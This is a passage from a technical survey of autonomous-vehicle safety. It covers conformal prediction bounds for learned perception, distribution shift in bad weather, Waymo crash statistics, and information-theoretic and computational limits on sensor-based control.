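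Such a margin doesn't help if the perception system misses an object completely, because the software then has no gap to check. A wrong prediction can have the same effect. In Tempe, the paths that Uber's software predicted could have satisfied a rule based on them for much of the approach.

The assumptions about other drivers are just as important. If the front car can brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap rises to 32 m. A rear car that kept only 29 m could hit it at about 5 m/s. If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, the rear car needs 54 m. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, because one of its assumptions is false.

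When another driver breaks the rules, RSS may show that the automated car was not to blame. That helps assign responsibility, but it doesn't protect the people in either car. In the wrong-way example, the automated car might obey every rule and still crash. A guarantee that covered only pedestrians in crosswalks would have left out pedestrians crossing elsewhere, a common danger on the road in Tempe.

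### The cost of caution

Planning for the worst case can make a car very slow. If a child might step out from behind a van 3 m ahead, a car with a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s² is guaranteed to stop in time only at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) or less. On a street full of parked vans, it would have to drive this slowly the whole way. The required following distances can also slow the car in dense traffic, where other drivers may move into a 54 m gap and force it to drop back again.

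Caution can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for every possible pedestrian may cause a rear-end collision. RSS makes the following driver responsible for keeping enough distance, but a designer who wants to prevent injuries must also model that driver.

One reply is that many precautions have only small drawbacks. Slowing from 17.3 to 16.3 m/s because of the 3 m position error adds about a third of a second for every 100 m. A car can also reduce the uncertainty by moving. Suppose its sensor passes 1 m to the side of a van, and someone may be standing beyond the van, half a metre in from the line of its side. When the sensor is 10 m short of the van's far corner, the van hides such a person for 5 m beyond that corner. If the car moves over so that its sensor is 2 m from the van, the hidden stretch shrinks to 2.5 m, and a person who steps out has further to walk before reaching the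 car's path.

Designers can also keep a safe fallback in reserve. Under the backup method, a car can continue at its chosen speed as long as braking would still work for every state in the error set. This avoids unnecessary braking, but it can't raise the 3.9 m/s limit beside the van under the same assumptions.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a car plan only for reasonable behaviour, for example by assuming limits on how fast a hidden pedestrian can run or how hard the car in front can brake. Some such limits are necessary, since a car that had to allow for everything other drivers might do could never move. But tightening a limit can raise the car's permitted speed without making anyone safer, because the guarantee then excludes some crashes. Designers should therefore publish their limits and compare them with recorded behaviour, including that of people who break traffic rules.

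## Statistical evidence about learned perception

A cautious controller needs an upper bound on the error in its estimate. For a lidar, engineers can calculate one from physics, using the accuracy of its timing. They can't do the same for a neural network that turns a camera image into "pedestrian, 18 m ahead", because its error can depend on the pedestrian's coat, the shop window behind them or the shadows, and a measurement model would have to predict the effect of all these. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) explains that researchers usually collect statistics on the network's errors instead. The bound then comes from recorded cases with known true answers.

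### Calibration

Detectors attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each object they report. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.9 really exist. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) use a detector that also estimates the variance of each coordinate of an object's bounding box. They note that these raw variances are typically miscalibrated, and correct the variances by using labelled cases to fit a curve from the estimated uncertainty to the observed uncertainty.

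Calibration is a fairly weak property because it concerns averages. If 30% of a detector's boxes contain real objects, giving every box a confidence of 0.3 makes the detector perfectly calibrated but useless for telling real objects from false detections. Detections with a confidence of 0.9 could be correct 98% of the time by day and only 58% at night, and still average 90% if a fifth of them are at night.

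*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses density-based corrections, which account for how common an input is. They gave better calibration than standard corrections on ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a network's past errors, such as its errors in estimating the distance to a pedestrian, to build an error set with a stated probability of containing the truth.

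1. Engineers set aside n labelled cases that they did not use to train the network.
2. They give each case a score, such as the difference between the estimated and true distances.
3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. In a new case, the error set contains every distance within q of the network's estimate.

The set contains the true distance with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it also holds for an inaccurate one, though the set will then be large.

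With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m and the network estimates 18 m, the error set runs from 17.2 to 18.8 m, and a controller can plan for 17.2 m.

This set is equally wide whether the view is clear or blurred. Ries and colleagues divide each error by the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty before ranking the scores, which makes the set narrower when the detector is more certain. On three driving datasets, this reduced a standard penalty for wide intervals and misses by up to 39% without lowering coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the truth.

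### How many cases a bound needs

The threshold has to be one of the n scores, so k can't exceed n, which means

n ≥ 1/α − 1

Nine calibration cases are enough for α = 0.1, but α = 0.001 needs 999. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) uses the convention that the threshold is infinite when there are too few cases, so the error set includes every possible distance. With exactly 999 cases, the threshold is the largest error in the calibration data, so a single wrong label can make the set uselessly wide. Ries and colleagues divide α equally among a box's four coordinates, which raises the minimum to 3,999 cases when α is 0.001 for the whole box.

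The probability 1 − α is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers could have drawn. If they draw 999 independent cases and set α to one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that their threshold fails more than once in a thousand cases, and a 5% chance that it fails more than three times in a thousand. To be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand cases, they need 2,995 calibration cases.

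The guarantee also averages over situations. If a tenth of pedestrians are children, a set that covers 95% of adults and only 45% of children still has 90% coverage. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, which improved coverage in Ries and colleagues' tests. Turnquist instead divides the system's states into groups, because perception errors vary with the state. Either way, each group needs its own minimum number of cases.

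Even a correct bound of one in a thousand applies only to a single estimate. At that rate and ten frames a second, the truth would fall outside the error set once every 100 seconds on average.

### Missed objects and bad weather

Conformal risk control, a related method, limits how many objects the network misses altogether. It calibrates the confidence threshold τ that a detection must reach before the car acts on it. To keep false alarms down, engineers choose the highest τ for which

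n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average fraction of objects missed in n calibration images. The expected fraction missed in a new image is then at most α, again assuming exchangeability.

Weather often breaks that assumption. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied the method to a widely used camera detector and allowed it to miss up to 20% of objects. On real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each condition kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night brought misses back within 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the output useless for deciding when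 to brake.

A 20% miss rate is far too high for a car that relies on one camera. The bad-weather dataset has only 1,027 images, or about 257 per condition, so the formula could not certify a miss rate below about 0.4% even if the detector found every object.

Separate thresholds also require the car to know which condition it is in, and Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. They propose a rule that doesn't require the car to know the weather. The designer chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it avoids λp units of expected harm from a miss and adds 1 − p from a false alarm, so the car should keep it when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, the car keeps every box with at least a 1% chance of being real. The rule makes the trade-off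 explicit, but it needs calibrated probabilities in all weathers and does not yet guarantee a miss rate.

The effect of weather also varies between objects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear days. Their performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, while their performance on buses fell by more than 50% in rain and snow and by more than 75% at night.

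### Correcting for distribution shift

A change like this between the calibration cases and the later ones is a distribution shift. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is d, the coverage can fall by up to d. If α is 0.1% and d is only 1%, the permitted failure rate rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. In image classification tests in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 87% under mild image noise to 50% under severe noise. Methods that allowed for a shift held up better, but also got worse as the noise increased.

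One correction is to prepare for the worst condition in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on unknown mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The standard method missed its coverage target on some mixtures. The worst-case version met the target on all of them but greatly exceeded it, which generally means larger prediction sets. The paper's adaptive methods also met the target, with less excess coverage. None of these methods can correct for a kind of data that the calibration set lacks.

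*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) corrects the threshold using unlabelled data from the new conditions. This is practical because a car can record images in fog long before anyone labels them. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) generate artificial data for the changed environment and add a margin for the difference between artificial and real data. They tested this in simulation.

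Engineers can also monitor for a shift by comparing each new error with the old ones, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes. The test resembles a series of bets in which a gambler stakes half of their money each time on the next error being larger than the median of the old ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying their money by 100. If rain makes 80% of errors larger than the old median, the gambler will typically reach that multiple within about 25 cases. But the test needs the true answer in each new case, and a car that has missed a pedestrian has no record of the miss unless another sensor or a person supplies one.

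### Frames from the same drive

A car camera recording ten frames a second collects 999 images in about 100 seconds, all from the same street in the same light. These images nominally meet the minimum sample size for a one-in-a-thousand error rate, but they contain much less information than images from 999 separate encounters.

Barber and Pananjady work out how much coverage this costs. For a network that handles each frame separately, the loss is at most

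τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap of τ frames, where β(τ) measures how strongly frames that far apart still depend on each other. Suppose that frames more than ten seconds apart are independent, so β(100) is zero. With 1,000 calibration frames, the loss could be as much as 10 percentage points, and a 90% guarantee falls to 80%. With 100,000 frames, or nearly three hours of driving, it is at most 0.1 points. That hardly matters for a 90% guarantee, but it doubles the permitted failure rate for a guarantee of 99.9%.

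The result explains why conformal prediction often works well on time series even though they violate its main assumption. The result requires the process to be stationary, meaning that the mix of conditions does not change over time, so it does not apply when a system calibrated in sunshine encounters fog. It also concerns only average coverage, so failures can still come in runs, and a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame may well miss them in the next ten.

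### When the car's plan changes the data

When a car changes its plan to pass closer to a pedestrian, the pedestrian may step back, so prediction errors recorded under the old plan no longer represent those under the new one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Their software predicted that a pedestrian would walk at a constant velocity, and drew a region around the predicted path that should contain the real path 90% of the time. The prediction ignored that the simulated pedestrian also moved away from the car.

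Ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on pedestrians who did not react to the car, gave a prediction region with a radius of 0.54 in the simulation's units. Once the pedestrians reacted, the region contained almost none of their actual paths. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed at first, because each new radius changed the plan, which changed the pedestrians' behaviour again.

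The corrected method adds an allowance for the change:

new radius ≥ error threshold under the old plan + b × change in plan

Here b is the most that the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the plan. The car started with a very large radius and reduced it over successive rounds until it settled at about 0.78. Coverage stayed at the 90% target, which required a larger margin around the pedestrian.

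In a second simulation, with six drones, every method avoided collisions, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had been trained to avoid collisions. The evidence for the correction therefore comes mainly from the pedestrian simulation, where the pedestrian followed a simple formula. On a real street, nobody knows b exactly, and some people step forward when a car slows down.

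*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) handles the same feedback differently, by reweighting the calibration data to account for the choice of a new policy. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers a system that repeated retraining has brought close to a stable point, where its predictions fit the data its own use produces. The remaining loss of coverage is proportional to the distance from that point and to how strongly the system affects the data.

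### Two detectors that miss the same object

A second detector looks like an easy way to reach a very low miss rate. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one case in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss one in a million. If the lidar detector misses a tenth of the cases that the camera detector missed, the joint rate is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is a hundred times higher.

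A shared condition can easily produce this result. If 1% of cases occur in dense fog, where each detector misses 10% of objects, and neither misses anything in clear air, then each misses one case in a thousand overall. Even if their misses in the fog are independent, both miss the same object in 1% of foggy cases, or one case in 10,000 overall.

Engineers therefore need to measure how often the second detector fails on the cases the first one missed. A million labelled cases would contain about 1,000 misses by the camera. If the lidar also missed 100 of those, the engineers would have a good estimate of the joint rate. Labels made from the same camera and lidar data could leave out the objects that both detectors missed, so the labels should come from another source.

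### What test miles can show

Road tests measure the whole system, including any errors that its detectors share. If crashes occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. After n miles without a crash, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

In 2016, the research organisation RAND applied this calculation to road deaths. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

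At the time, this seemed a nearly impossible amount of testing. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, and were adding millions more each week. The company still doesn't compare deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance.

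### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo's published figures imply roughly these totals for the same distance:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
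| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. The result for injuries has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which the car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. It also raises the human injury figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

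The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

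The two sources differ more on individual cities. IIHS found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. They measure different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo's weighting towards busier streets may also contribute to the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

*Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, helps explain the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better perception can do less to prevent a crash caused by a driver approaching from behind.

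A more serious limitation is that the record covers only certain roads and weather. The comparison excludes freeways, where several of Waymo's recalls arose, and its cities get hardly any snow. It doesn't adjust for time of day, and it combines many versions of the software, so an update that made driving worse could take a while to show up in the data. Crash counts also leave out harm without a collision, such as a stopped robotaxi delaying an ambulance.

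Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by a similar amount. This is a good reply, and the large reduction in pedestrian injuries supports it.

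Outsiders can't make the same comparison for other companies, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS warns that the US reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. *Rise of the machines* calls its own method of reading every report unsustainable.

### Rare conditions behind a good average

Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that human drivers meet. The argument is convincing for situations that arise regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much weaker for rare ones.

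A car could crash a tenth as often as the average human driver in 99.9% of its miles and 100 times as often in the remaining 0.1%, and its overall crash rate would still be 80% below the human average. The overall rate alone would not reveal the problem, but investigators who recorded the conditions of each crash would probably notice it, because half of the crashes would occur in that 0.1% of miles.

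A perfect record in a rare condition may be weak evidence of safety. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in dense fog, that would be about 271,000 miles. With no injury crashes in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 11 per million miles, almost three times the human benchmark for all conditions. A situation that arises once every 10 million miles would have occurred only about 27 times. If the cars had handled all 27 correctly, their true failure rate in that situation could still be about one in ten.

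Deliberately testing a detector in rare conditions takes far fewer encounters than waiting for those conditions to occur in ordinary driving. If engineers test a detector on 3,000 independent encounters in fog and it misses none, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand in fog. If one ordinary encounter in a thousand is foggy, they would need about three million ordinary encounters to collect the same evidence. They can produce the fog on a test track or in simulation, but then they have to show that the detector makes similar errors in real fog, which again requires labelled recordings from the road.

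## How sensing limits the best possible controller

Testing a perception network shows how well that network works, but not how much better another could do with the same sensors. The Cramér–Rao bound gives part of the answer, a limit on how accurate any estimate can be. But a robot with an easy task may do well even with a poor estimate. Other results limit how well the robot can do the task, whatever algorithm turns its measurements into actions.

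### Bits per step

Suppose a controller steers an unstable machine over a slow data link. A single number x describes the machine's state, and it doubles at every step:

x(k+1) = 2 x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The controller chooses u, and the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in either direction. If x is known to lie in an interval of width W, one bit can identify which half contains x, which cuts the width to W/2. The next step doubles the width back to W, and the disturbance adds 0.2. The action u shifts the interval but doesn't narrow it. With one bit per step, the interval therefore widens by 0.2 each time, and no controller can guarantee that x stays near zero.

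With two bits, the controller learns which quarter of the interval contains x. The width then changes from W to W/2 + 0.2 at each step and settles at 0.4. Alternating between one bit and two bits also works, with the width switching between 0.6 and 0.8. The machine needs more than one bit per step on average.

For a linear system with several state variables, the set of possible states expands along each unstable direction by a factor |λ|, the magnitude of the corresponding eigenvalue of A. Each bit can at best halve the set's volume, so the controller needs

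bits per step > sum of log₂|λ| over all unstable directions

By the data-rate theorem, a system with factors of 2, 4 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The third direction needs none because errors along it shrink on their own. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the theorem's more general versions, and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy systems.

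The required data rate is often tiny. If a 1 m stick with its weight at the top starts to fall, its tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so a controller needs only about 4.5 bits a second to balance it, while a camera sends millions. *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for humanoid robots and automated cars, the bottleneck has moved from the communication link to the sensor.

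On many links that introduce errors, a controller may keep the average squared state finite but can't guarantee that the state will always stay within fixed limits. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter show that for many noisy links, the probability that the state exceeds a given size falls only as a power of that size. High enough powers of the state therefore have an infinite average, much as the squared error did when too many measurements failed to arrive.

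### The information in a fixed sensor

Engineers can choose how a data link encodes the state, but physics largely determines how a sensor responds to it. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves a version of the theorem for a fixed sensor. On average, new readings must provide an amount of information about the unstable part of the state that is at least the same sum of log₂|λ|.

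Their proof tracks the entropy of the belief, which measures in bits how spread out the belief is. At each step, the unstable dynamics add log₂|λ| bits for each unstable direction, and the new reading removes some. If the readings remove fewer bits on average than the dynamics add, the entropy grows without limit. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so a bounded mean squared error would also bound the entropy. The error must therefore be unbounded too.

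Suppose the doubling machine's sensor outputs 1 for any x above 1 and −1 for any x below −1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. By a formula in the same paper, each reading gives at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits. If σ is above 0.58, this is less than one bit, and no algorithm can keep the average squared state bounded.

If the sensor had an unlimited range, a controller could stabilise the machine at any noise level, because a larger prediction error makes each reading more informative. With Gaussian noise and no disturbance, the variance of the Kalman filter's prediction error settles at three times the variance of the sensor noise. At that level, each reading provides exactly one bit of information, but the error may still be far too large for the machine's purpose.

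Exceeding the required rate isn't always enough. Suppose a belief puts a pedestrian at either exactly the front or exactly the rear of a van. The belief has very low entropy, but the error of the best single estimate is still half the van's length. Li and colleagues therefore add a term for how far the belief is from a Gaussian. They prove that, for systems without disturbances, the resulting rate is sufficient under further conditions.

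### A ceiling on reward

Most tasks require more than stability. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a limit for any task whose success can be scored between 0 and 1. For a single decision, it depends on two numbers. One is r₀, the best expected reward a robot could get without looking at its sensor. The other is the mutual information I, which is the average number of bits a reading gives about the state. The best expected reward r with the sensor then satisfies

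r log₂(r/r₀) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − r₀)) ≤ I

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities r and r₀. The largest r that satisfies the inequality is a ceiling for every policy. Majumdar and colleagues call this ceiling the task-relevant information potential.

The bound follows from comparing the real world with one in which the sensor produces the same mix of readings at random, regardless of the state. No policy can earn more than r₀ in that second world. The divergence between the two worlds is exactly I, and calculating a reward from the state and the reading can't increase it, so the difference between the rewards in the two worlds is limited by I. This is a form of the generalised Fano inequality. Fano's original result limits how accurately anyone can guess a signal from a noisy reading. This version is tighter than earlier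 generalisations because it solves for the largest r directly.

In the wrong-way driver example, the two possible states require opposite lanes. If both are equally likely, a car that ignores its sensors survives half the time. If a car's sensor readings provide half a bit of information about the other driver's choice, the car can survive at most 89% of the time. A car can reach this limit with a sensor that indicates the correct lane 89% of the time, since such a sensor provides half a bit.

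The value of information depends on the task. A sensor reading that provides a tenth of a bit of information could raise the success rate from 50% to at most 68% on one task, and from 90% to at most 99% on another.

The term "task-relevant" is slightly misleading, because I measures information about the whole state. If the state includes the oncoming car's number plate and a camera can read it, I rises and so does the ceiling, even though the plate doesn't show which lane the driver will choose. The ceiling is still valid, but it may be too high to be useful. Analysts can avoid this by leaving irrelevant details out of the state.

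For a task with several steps, the method works backwards. It calculates a ceiling for the last step, adds it to the reward available at the step before, applies the inequality again, and repeats this back to the first step. It has to do this for every possible sequence of actions, which limits it to short tasks with a finite set of actions.

### Three robot tasks

Majumdar and colleagues tested how close real policies come to the ceiling. In their first example, the lava problem, a robot moves left or right along a row of five cells, with the goal in the middle and lava at one end. It starts in a random cell other than the lava, and it can't leave the goal or the lava once it gets there. At each of five time steps, it earns a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

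The robot can do well without a sensor. Moving left, then right, then right again brings it to the goal from every starting cell and earns 3.425 on average, while a robot that always knew its cell would earn 4.1. With a sensor that reports a random cell, the method gives a ceiling of 3.5, only 2% above what the plan without a sensor earns. For more accurate sensors, the ceiling was fairly close to the exact optimum. Calculating the ceiling took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the optimum.

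In the second example, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball for five steps. No fixed plan works well, because the ball is equally likely to drift either way. The robot used a Kalman filter and a controller that plans a few steps ahead. Its reward stayed below the ceiling at every noise level, and both fell as the noise increased. With a perfect sensor, the robot earned more than the ceiling for a sensor whose sideways position error had a standard deviation of 0.5 m. No algorithm using the noisier sensor could therefore match that reward.

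The third example is closer to driving. A robot with a depth sensor faces six randomly placed cylinders and chooses one of ten paths, and its reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. The sensor measures distance along several rays, with random errors, and sometimes misses an obstacle. With five rays, the ceiling was 79%, calculated with 95% confidence. A neural network using 50 rays exceeded that, avoiding collisions about 86% of the time. A network using a sensor with a 1.5 m range also exceeded the ceiling for a 0.9 m range.

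These comparisons are much stronger evidence than comparing the scores of two trained networks, because one network might score higher only because it was trained better. They show that, for this arrangement of obstacles, no amount of training could make five rays as good as 50. But if the 50-ray network had scored lower, at 0.75 for example, engineers couldn't have concluded anything about which sensor was better.

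The paper opens with the dispute over Tesla's use of cameras alone and asks whether this limits how low a car's collision rate can be. The method can't answer this yet because it needs a measurement model, and engineers don't have one for camera images of a street.

### Good control makes readings less informative

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) tries to correct a weakness in the ceiling for several steps. That ceiling measures the sensor's information using the states the system would reach without feedback. Without feedback, a car drifts all over the road, so a position reading reveals a lot. But a well-controlled car stays near the middle of its lane, so the same reading adds little to what the controller could already predict.

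If a state varies with a standard deviation of 1,000 and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1, a reading gives about ten bits. If control reduces the state's standard deviation to 1, a reading gives only half a bit, so a limit that assumes ten bits greatly overstates what the sensor can do.

Pacelli and Theodorou work with costs instead of rewards and calculate a floor under the cost of every controller. For a fixed sequence of actions u, chosen without a sensor, they define the free energy

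F(u) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β × cost)]

This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to lucky runs with low costs, and a larger β gives them more weight. If the readings supply at most I units of information over the whole task, the best possible cost J* satisfies

J* ≥ (smallest F(u) over all u) − I/β

for every positive β, so engineers can choose the β that gives the highest floor. The natural logarithm means that one bit counts as 0.69 units. For example, suppose every blind plan costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. A sensor that supplies 0.1 units can't bring the average cost below 2.8.

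They then use the fact that a controller with a low cost must keep the state close to its target, which limits how much the readings can reveal. Suppose an engineer hopes for a cost of 2. The readings could then supply only so much information, and the formula might show that no controller with that little information can get below 3, so a cost of 2 is impossible. Raising the proposed cost allows more information, which lowers the calculated minimum. The proposed cost and the calculated minimum meet at a single value, and no controller can get below it.

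Their formula also works for continuous actions and costs with no upper limit, which the earlier method can't handle. Their first test uses a single quantity that decays by 5% per step with small random disturbances, and the exact best cost is known. The floor was more than half of the best cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and more than 80% when it was about 10.

Those figures are less impressive than they seem, because the floor is close to the true optimum mainly when the sensor is almost useless. Without any control, the quantity would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.32. At a noise level of 2, even a perfect filter would reduce the variance of its error by only 18%.

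The second test was a simulated car that follows a figure of eight at constant speed and measures its position but not its heading. With sensor noise of 0.1, the floor was about 10% of a standard controller's cost. With the information from the uncontrolled system, the same formula gave a negative floor, which is no limit because costs can't be negative. The new floor is an improvement, but the best controller's cost could still be anywhere from about 10% to 100% of the standard controller's. The calculation also depends on a property of the cost that was estimated from samples, so it isn't yet a rigorous certificate.

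### The difficulty of finding the best policy

Even when the sensors provide enough information, a computer may be unable to work out how best to use it. Computer scientists study this problem with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP lists the possible states, actions and observations. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, the state determines the probabilities of each observation, and the agent collects rewards. For example, parents deciding when to feed a baby can't observe its hunger directly, but they can observe fussiness and the time since the last feed.

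If the agent could see the state, a computer could easily find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, storing one best action for each state and time. When the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. With two possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are about 10²⁶ possible histories after 20 steps.

Planning with beliefs is still difficult because there are also very many beliefs. Even if every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are about 20 million possible beliefs over 20 states and 43 trillion over 100.

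*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent can only partly observe its environment. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast method for this planning problem would give a fast method for all of them, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The paper also showed that an agent probably can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited time to prepare.

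Settling for an approximation doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later proofs that even getting within a fixed distance of the best reward is PSPACE-hard. Restricting the search to policies that use only the latest observation still leaves an NP-hard problem, and the best such policy may be far worse than the best one overall.

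Madani, Hanks and Condon prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem with no fixed end, whether some policy reaches a given level of reward. This holds even when later rewards count for less, but an approximation is then possible. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes less than 0.01% of the maximum total, so a planner can ignore it.

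These results concern the hardest cases, and particular problems can be easy. For example, the drifting buoy with its thruster has hidden states, but a Kalman filter and a simple rule solve it exactly.

### Observations that make planning easier

Golowich and colleagues looked for a condition on the sensors that makes planning faster. Their condition, which they call observability, is stricter than the rank test because it requires a single observation to be informative, whereas the rank test allows an agent to combine readings over time. If two beliefs differ by some amount, the probabilities of the next observation under those beliefs must differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets the condition with γ = ½.

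Under this condition, the starting belief affects a filter's estimate less and less over time, so the planner needs only the most recent observations. Planning time then grows quasipolynomially, which is faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much slower than an exponential. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reduce planning time to a fixed power.

This result describes how computing time grows, and the proven times are still far beyond any computer. With γ = ½ and 100 states, the proof guarantees that the expected difference between beliefs falls to 0.01 only after about 143 steps. With two actions and ten observations, there are about 10¹⁸⁶ histories of that length. Real filters may forget much faster, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

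To meet the condition, a sensor must distinguish every pair of beliefs about the state, not just every pair of states. Suppose a car's sensor checks one of two lanes at random and reports which lane it checked and whether that lane is free. Any two of the four possible states produce different mixes of readings. But a belief that both lanes are free or both are blocked, with equal probability, predicts the same readings as a belief that exactly one lane is free, with either lane equally likely. The sensor therefore fails the condition.

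In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (November 2026), Dobson, Jog and Shiu prove a similar result under a weaker condition. The condition is that some rule can guess the state from one observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. The lane sensor meets this condition with ρ = ½, because each reading leaves two possible states and the rule can pick one at random. After ten such guesses, the chance that all of them were wrong is below 0.1%. The planner can't identify which guesses were right, but it can keep track of the probabilities.

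Their condition is also easier to check, because a computer can find the largest possible ρ quickly, while finding the largest γ is NP-hard. Both conditions restrict the sensors but not the dynamics. This suits designers, who can often add a sensor but can't change how pedestrians move.

### Learned controllers that balance a stick

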